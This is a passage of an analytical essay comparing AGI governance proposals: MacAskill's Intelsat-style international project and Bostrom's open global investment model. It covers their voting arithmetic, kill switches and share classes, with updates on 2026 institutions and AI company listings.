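MacAskill turned the comparison into a proposal and a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the work tentative, expects many of the details to be wrong, and does not currently plan to continue it. He thinks most of the benefit would come from two features. The project should have at least a short monopoly on AGI, so that it can slow down when AI begins to accelerate AI research, and it should prevent the leading country from becoming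 a dictatorship.

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join, though Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei".

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
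| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23% | Countries only |

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations without the project's permission, and the project could change the threshold as algorithms improve. A non-member country would be "in good standing" if it verifiably kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It would receive part of the profits, access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would be shut out of all AI-related trade.

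The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, a drawback MacAskill accepts because a large lead would let the project stop and start when it chose. He wants to begin soon because, on current trends, the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments would find it very hard to spend ten times that on one project.

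The proposal includes several safeguards against the United States seizing everything once AGI exists. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, much like the dispersed plants proposed in 1946, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them so that at least six of the nine founders would be needed to decrypt them.

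MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which hides a secret key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. If the curve is of degree five, any six points determine it and so reveal the key, while five points are compatible with every possible key. The mathematics is sound, but a model normally has to be decrypted before it can run. Splitting the key therefore protects a stored copy well but does much less to protect a copy already running in an American data centre, which is the one the United States would be most likely to seize.

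### Counting the votes

The project's voting rules could matter far more than those of an ordinary international body. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. By default, the project's board would decide what the AI should obey. If superintelligence followed quickly, whoever controlled the board could in effect control everyone else.

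With 52 percent of the votes, the United States alone would decide all ordinary matters. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's proposal, the agreement of six of the nine founders. Major decisions include the AI's basic aims, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The draft treaty adds the choice of company, amendments and enforcement. The United States could block any of these, including a penalty against itself. Neither list includes budgets, although Intelsat's smaller members had some say over Intelsat's budgets.

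The nine founders together hold 67 percent, barely more than two thirds. If no one else supported a measure, even a small founder could block it. The United States needs another 14.7 percentage points from others to reach two thirds, which looks like a real constraint.

But this assumes that all equity counts towards the total. Companies can buy shares but can't vote with them, and neither the draft treaty nor the footnotes Forethought published with the proposal specify whether those shares are included. It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote without joining, because the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only.

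| Equity included in the count | US share of the votes | Further votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 23% for sale, if companies buy it | 52/77 = 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' equity | 52/67 = 77.6% | None |

With 52 percent of the equity, the United States has a two-thirds majority on its own once 22 percent is excluded from the count, since 52 is two thirds of 78. If unsold shares were also excluded, it would have that majority from the project's first day.

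Only the founders' rule would then restrain the United States, by requiring five of its eight partners to agree. That rule is in MacAskill's proposal but missing from the voting clause of his draft treaty. On the reading most favourable to Washington, the treaty would let the United States amend it alone. MacAskill plainly doesn't intend this, because he wants meaningful constraints on American power in the most important decisions. Intelsat's formula would avoid the problem, because it required American votes plus a fixed percentage from other members, which made the allies' consent necessary however large the American share became.

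### Whom the design reassures

The United States has the most reason to be satisfied with the plan. It would share the cost, attract foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate, and secure its supply of chips, while keeping control of most decisions. MacAskill also lists threats that allies could make if the United States refused to share, such as withholding chipmaking equipment or building a rival project. He admits that many of these are far from what governments would consider today, but expects that to change if leaders come to believe that AGI is close. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would have to concede so little.

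That last point is also a weakness of the plan, because terms under which the United States gives up little may not protect anyone else much. The United States would give up a good deal by accepting the kill switches, and MacAskill concedes in a footnote that it plausibly wouldn't. As a fallback, he proposes that each founder own part of the computing hardware and be able to destroy only that part. An ally could then reduce what the project can do but could not stop the United States from using the remaining hardware.

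The allies' main reason to join is that if the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over it and could end up with no power at all. MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model to illustrate how partners could reduce the risk of autocracy. They assume that each leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of trying to make the project autocratic, and that *n* leaders would have to cooperate to succeed. The chance of autocracy is then 0.2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 0.16 percent for four leaders. However, if the United States could take over the data centres without help, *n* would be one and the risk would be 20 percent.

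The model also treats the leaders' ambitions as independent. A commenter using the name Ebenezer Dukakis doubted that national borders would separate political factions so neatly, because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. One movement could win power in several member countries, and the coalition would then have a single point of failure. Another reader objected that nobody has tested democratic government when elected leaders could seize so much power so quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar could reply that corporate boards are even less tested, and that they expect governments to take over a private AGI project anyway, hastily and without partners. This seems a fair defence of preferring government control to company control, but it doesn't answer the objection to concentrating AGI in one project.

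China would get much less. It could buy equity and vote, but it would have no kill switch, no share of the encrypted weights and no place among the founders, who must agree to major decisions. If every country were in good standing, China would receive a little under 1 percent of the equity from the reserved 10 percent, half of which is divided equally among countries and half by population. In return it would have to stop training frontier models and submit to verification while a project with an American majority went on to build superintelligence, a sequence much like the one the Soviet Union objected to in 1946.

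The plan also has to account for China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. Unless China stopped or fell far behind, the project would have a lead but not the monopoly that MacAskill counts on for much of the benefit. Excluding China from AI trade might push it to join, but might equally persuade it to race harder.

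Other countries would receive money and promises, but probably no vote unless they bought one. MacAskill calls the small group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. He and Hadshar also argue that wider democracy would add relatively little. They say that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. They count this way because they want those in charge to hold diverse moral views. This argument does not address the case of the Azerbaijani villager imagined by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, who bears the risk but has no say in it.

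MacAskill and Hadshar have a good reason for fixing each country's votes, since a country could otherwise gain power by creating digital citizens. Fixed votes could become very unfair over time, so they want the arrangement to be temporary. The draft treaty requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. But five years after AGI may be too late for anyone to make the United States renegotiate.

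MacAskill tentatively prefers his project to three alternatives. A purely American project would be less bureaucratic and might keep secrets more easily. Well-regulated private companies might innovate more and concentrate power less. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but he considers it less feasible. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks it more likely that AI-driven software progress will be relatively modest and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for such a drastic institution. Bostrom has objections to international projects and would open ownership to private investors around the world.

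### What governments have built so far

Existing institutions most closely resemble the scientific commission that Ho and colleagues proposed. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who, according to the UN, serve in a personal capacity. It published a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Ho and colleagues had warned that politics could undermine such a body.

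The Dialogue, open to all 193 UN member states, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts attendance at 2,200 people from more than 100 countries. The United States took part only at working level. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments that mainly want access to AI may find MacAskill's offer of models and profits more attractive than a safety treaty, even if they get no vote.

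The second Global Dialogue on AI will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must seek common understandings on priorities before a wider UN review in September 2027. The General Assembly has so far authorised no Dialogue after New York. None of this yet amounts to the standards agency that Dafoe considered the most feasible of his four models.

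Governments are meanwhile forming separate groups. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will probably be based in Shanghai. The American-led Pax Silica initiative had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the Netherlands and Germany, two of MacAskill's proposed founders. Pax Silica includes some of the countries an Intelsat for AGI would need, but its declaration is not binding and concerns supply chain security rather than joint control of AI.

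## Shares open to the world: Bostrom's open global investment model

Governments are discussing joint projects that would control the systems private companies are already building. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting the companies continue developing these systems and allowing investors everywhere to own shares in them. He calls this basically an improved status quo. He is not strongly convinced that it is the best model, but wants people to be able to compare it with more radical proposals. He intends it only for the period before full superintelligence.

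The working paper cites Dafoe's 2018 agenda, among other works, on the strain that institutions will face as AI advances. It also applies much the same test as Dafoe, which is whether powerful actors would find an arrangement attractive enough to adopt and keep supporting.

The model has five features. Companies building AGI encourage wide international shareholding, and they adopt stronger internal governance than ordinary large firms. The companies and their host country reduce the risk of expropriation, where a state takes a business or its profits from the owners. The host government sets a framework for responsible AI development, perhaps as a partner in the business. States add any international agreements that prove desirable and feasible.

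Bostrom's most detailed example is AGI Corp, an American company that sells shares on a stock exchange to individuals, pension funds and state-owned investment funds around the world. Rival powers may also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit all humanity hold a significant portion. The US government can still ban unsafe products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. AGI Corp also adopts legal defences that multinationals use against seizure and spreads its data centres across several countries.

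In this single-company version, governments help AGI Corp gain a large lead by subsidizing it, restricting competitors' chips and waiving antitrust law. The lead would let it pause for safety work without losing the race. The many-company version omits this help and is closer to today's market. Competition should bring faster progress and lower prices, but a company that holds back a harmful product may lose the sale to another.

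*Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, reaches a similar conclusion even though it assumes that safe AGI products are possible and that some funders will accept lower profits to get them. The company they fund still cannot minimise the harm from unrestricted products that its for-profit rivals release. Charities that own shares in one of several AGI companies could therefore restrain that company without making the market much safer. Bostrom does not favour either of the two versions.

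### Profits without votes

AGI Corp could have several classes of shares. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote, a Class B share has 10 and a Class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. The company might reserve B and C for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allocate C to key parties as founders' shares.

Suppose every share earns the same profit, and for every 900 Class A shares there are 99 Class B shares and one Class C share.

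| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of profit | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 900 | 90% | 31% |
| B | 99 | 10 | 990 | 9.9% | 34% |
| C | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 35% |

Shareholders entitled to a thousandth of the profits have more votes than those entitled to nine tenths. A country that bought the maximum 20 percent stake entirely in Class A shares would get a fifth of the profits and about 7 percent of the votes. Bostrom says both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread, but a company could have shareholders in every country while a handful of people control it.

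### What a stake does for a rival

Bostrom argues that open ownership is reassuring because it gives people who could wreck the project a stake in its success. A politician or financier with money in AGI Corp has a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Multinationals already bring in prominent local families as co-investors for the same reason when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with uncertain rule of law. A foreign government with shares would collect profits and have some say even if its own companies lost the race, so it would have less reason to race recklessly or sabotage the leader.

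Shares may also reassure people better than epsilon-magnanimity, the hope that a very rich winner would spare a little for everyone. Bostrom still thinks this hope is plausible, but he doubts it would seem realistic enough to comfort a worried rival before superintelligence arrives. Shares are more tangible, and their owners can watch the price rise.

A simple calculation suggests that owning shares in the leader would do little to discourage a rival from racing. Let *V* be the profits that go to the winner, *s* the fraction of the leader that the rival owns, and *q* the rival's chance of overtaking. To the rival, staying out of the race is worth *sV*, and racing is worth *qV* + (1 − *q*)*sV*, before costs. Racing therefore gains it *q*(1 − *s*)*V*, which a 20 percent stake reduces by only a fifth. This counts only money, and dividends alone will not satisfy a state that fears for its security.

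Bostrom accepts that shares would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today, but he thinks they might if racing clearly carried an extremely high risk of disaster. That seems right, because a rival would then be weighing the gain from racing against the risk of losing everything it has, and a modest stake could be enough to persuade it to stop.

### Is it fairer than a public project?

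Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for the US project, assuming that all Americans have equal stakes in the project and nobody else has any.

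The second figure comes from plotting the running total of what people own, with the world's population ordered from the smallest stake to the largest. The line stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people, then rises at a constant rate to 100 percent over the 4.2 percent who are American. The triangle under it has an area of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021. The coefficient is 1 minus twice this area, or 0.958, which equals 1 minus the American share of the population.

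By the same rule, a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 represents as much inequality as a world where 8 to 10 percent of people own everything in equal parts and the rest own nothing. On this measure, Bostrom's model is more equal than the US project but still extremely unequal.

The comparison also leaves out votes, which companies could concentrate much further by issuing different classes of shares. Even with one class, fund managers would cast many of the votes. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about 25 percent of the votes in S&P 500 companies, and he likens them to elected representatives. He also treats AGI shares as if they were distributed like other shares, although founders and early investors often hold large blocks. People with no savings would own nothing directly, whereas the poorest American would have a full stake in the public project. Bostrom suggests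 that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for the poor, and that taxes on profits would spread the gains further.

The result also depends on which proposal is compared with Bostrom's model. In MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, the eight partners of the United States have about 5 percent of the world's people, and 10 percent of the equity is reserved for other countries in good standing. If all remaining countries qualify for that 10 percent, each country's share belongs equally to its citizens, and nobody has yet bought the remaining equity, the coefficient is about 0.80, considerably better than that of Bostrom's model.

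Wei Dai, a cryptographer, raised a different kind of unfairness in the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Dai, who had declined to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion to avoid contributing to existential risk, objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating money from people who followed the existing rules, and that governments could still add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion. Such a tax would limit the windfall without changing who holds the voting power.

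### Seizure, export bans and slow regulators

The host government could still seize the company. Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be more vulnerable to this than a defence contractor, because it might earn huge profits, employ relatively few people and be blamed for mass unemployment. His main answer is that American property law binds the government more tightly than American treaties do. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the Second World War, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. Even when a treaty has been ratified, American courts follow a later act of Congress that conflicts with it. The Constitution, by contrast, requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce this.

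But compensation protects an investor's money much better than an investor's vote. Bostrom's historical examples include the Black Hills, which the United States seized from the Sioux in 1876 and 1877. A century later the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. A state that bought shares to influence AGI would be in a similar position if it lost them, because money would not replace the influence. Emergency laws also allow Washington to freeze or seize foreign assets in a crisis, when a rival would most need to rely on its shares.

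Another reader on LessWrong argued that President Trump had left the US government unable to credibly guarantee anything. Bostrom answered that foreigners still want American assets, and that yields on 30-year US government bonds were not high by historical standards. This is decent evidence that investors expect repayment, but it doesn't show that they expect the United States to let foreigners keep a say in its most important strategic technology.

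For physical protection, Bostrom suggests that several countries could each send regular approval messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, they would stop once six countries withheld theirs. The United States would first have to accept this arrangement, as it would MacAskill's kill switches.

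The US government could also respect every shareholder's rights and still refuse to export the best AI. Bostrom thinks rivals might keep their own projects for this reason, but argues that they would have even stronger reasons to do so if the US government or a closely held company built AGI. This is a fair defence of his model against those two alternatives, but any reassurance a rival gets would still depend on dividends.

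Bostrom agrees that regulation may also be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He proposes regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or a public-private partnership. He also argues that both the company and the host government can veto a dangerous system under his model, while a government project has only one veto. But closer involvement makes it easier for the government to control the company and perhaps to seize it. Bostrom recognises that shareholders would then need extra safeguards.

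### The case against international projects

Bostrom thinks a project modelled on Intelsat or CERN would take longer to set up than AGI Corp and be less welcome to existing AI companies. It would need vast sums from governments, while AGI Corp could raise them from investors. It would probably have a new and untested legal structure. It would also struggle to prevent the theft of dangerous models, because its staff would come from all over the world and some might have diplomatic protection. CERN doesn't have this problem because fundamental physics doesn't depend on such secrecy.

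A joint project would not stop competitors either, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from building a rival, Intersputnik. Only a binding agreement to close competing projects would create a monopoly, and Bostrom suspects that states willing to sign one might also accept a single company with open shares. This is the least convincing step in his argument, because China might close its own projects for an organisation it helped to govern but not for a company under American law. Bostrom concedes that this is possible, and grants that a joint government project might seem more legitimate and would probably pay less of its profit to the United States in tax.

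*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an October 2025 overview that combines Bostrom's opinions with its own judgments, broadly agrees with him about feasibility. It estimates that his model would take months to set up, while international projects would take years. But it rates international projects slightly higher on their ability to enforce safety standards, which matters a great deal if the main danger is a badly designed superintelligence.

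If governments take over private AGI projects anyway, as MacAskill and Hadshar expect, an open company could become a national project just when its foreign shareholders most needed protection. A reader on LessWrong feared the opposite, that the company would become powerful enough to block later reform and make a temporary arrangement permanent. Bostrom's model has no expiry date, unlike MacAskill's draft treaty.

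A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to halt dangerous AI development, challenged Bostrom's claim that every governance model shares the risk of an AI taking over on its own. An agreement to stop AI development before superintelligence would address that risk directly. Bostrom thinks developers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut it down. His paper compares ways of developing AGI without asking whether anyone should develop it, and the researcher is right that this leaves out an important alternative.

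### How close the companies are in December 2026

When Bostrom wrote in mid-2025, Alphabet and Meta had publicly traded shares, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Of the five, only OpenAI is still private. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, about two thousand times the valuation at which Dai had declined to invest. The company set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for individual investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

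OpenAI has postponed its own stock market listing until it can "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). At the end of September, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors instead.

Wider ownership has not brought much wider control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a division of profits and votes more extreme than the invented case above. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elect most of the board. Ordinary investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each, and business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which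 have almost no votes.

Anthropic's Class A shares carry at most 49.9 percent of the vote, however many exist, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Their owners "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. The fund to which Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares holds Class N shares, so it adds no public influence over the company. The trust resembles the independent, mission-driven owners that Bostrom wants, and it has more power than he asks for them to have. But it gives foreign governments no say, and reassuring them is a large part of his case.

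Foreign ownership also faces legal limits. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block foreign investors from taking control of a company, and sometimes from buying a significant minority stake. It can also demand a cap on foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Chinese investors could therefore buy close to 20 percent only if US policy became friendlier. China's own limits on foreign investment, and its control over domestic companies, make a Chinese AGI Corp even harder to achieve. Bostrom says this makes such a company less likely but not less desirable.

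The US government's framework for responsible AI development is still mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI in general. According to Basu, the one-page accord asks the companies for four layers of checks, including outside reviews and supervision by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*.

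Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Basu notes that its vague mention of future "laws or regulations" leaves room for a tougher federal regime. For now, the accord provides a weak version of the safety oversight that Bostrom's model needs, but none of its reported terms protects foreign shareholders against expropriation.
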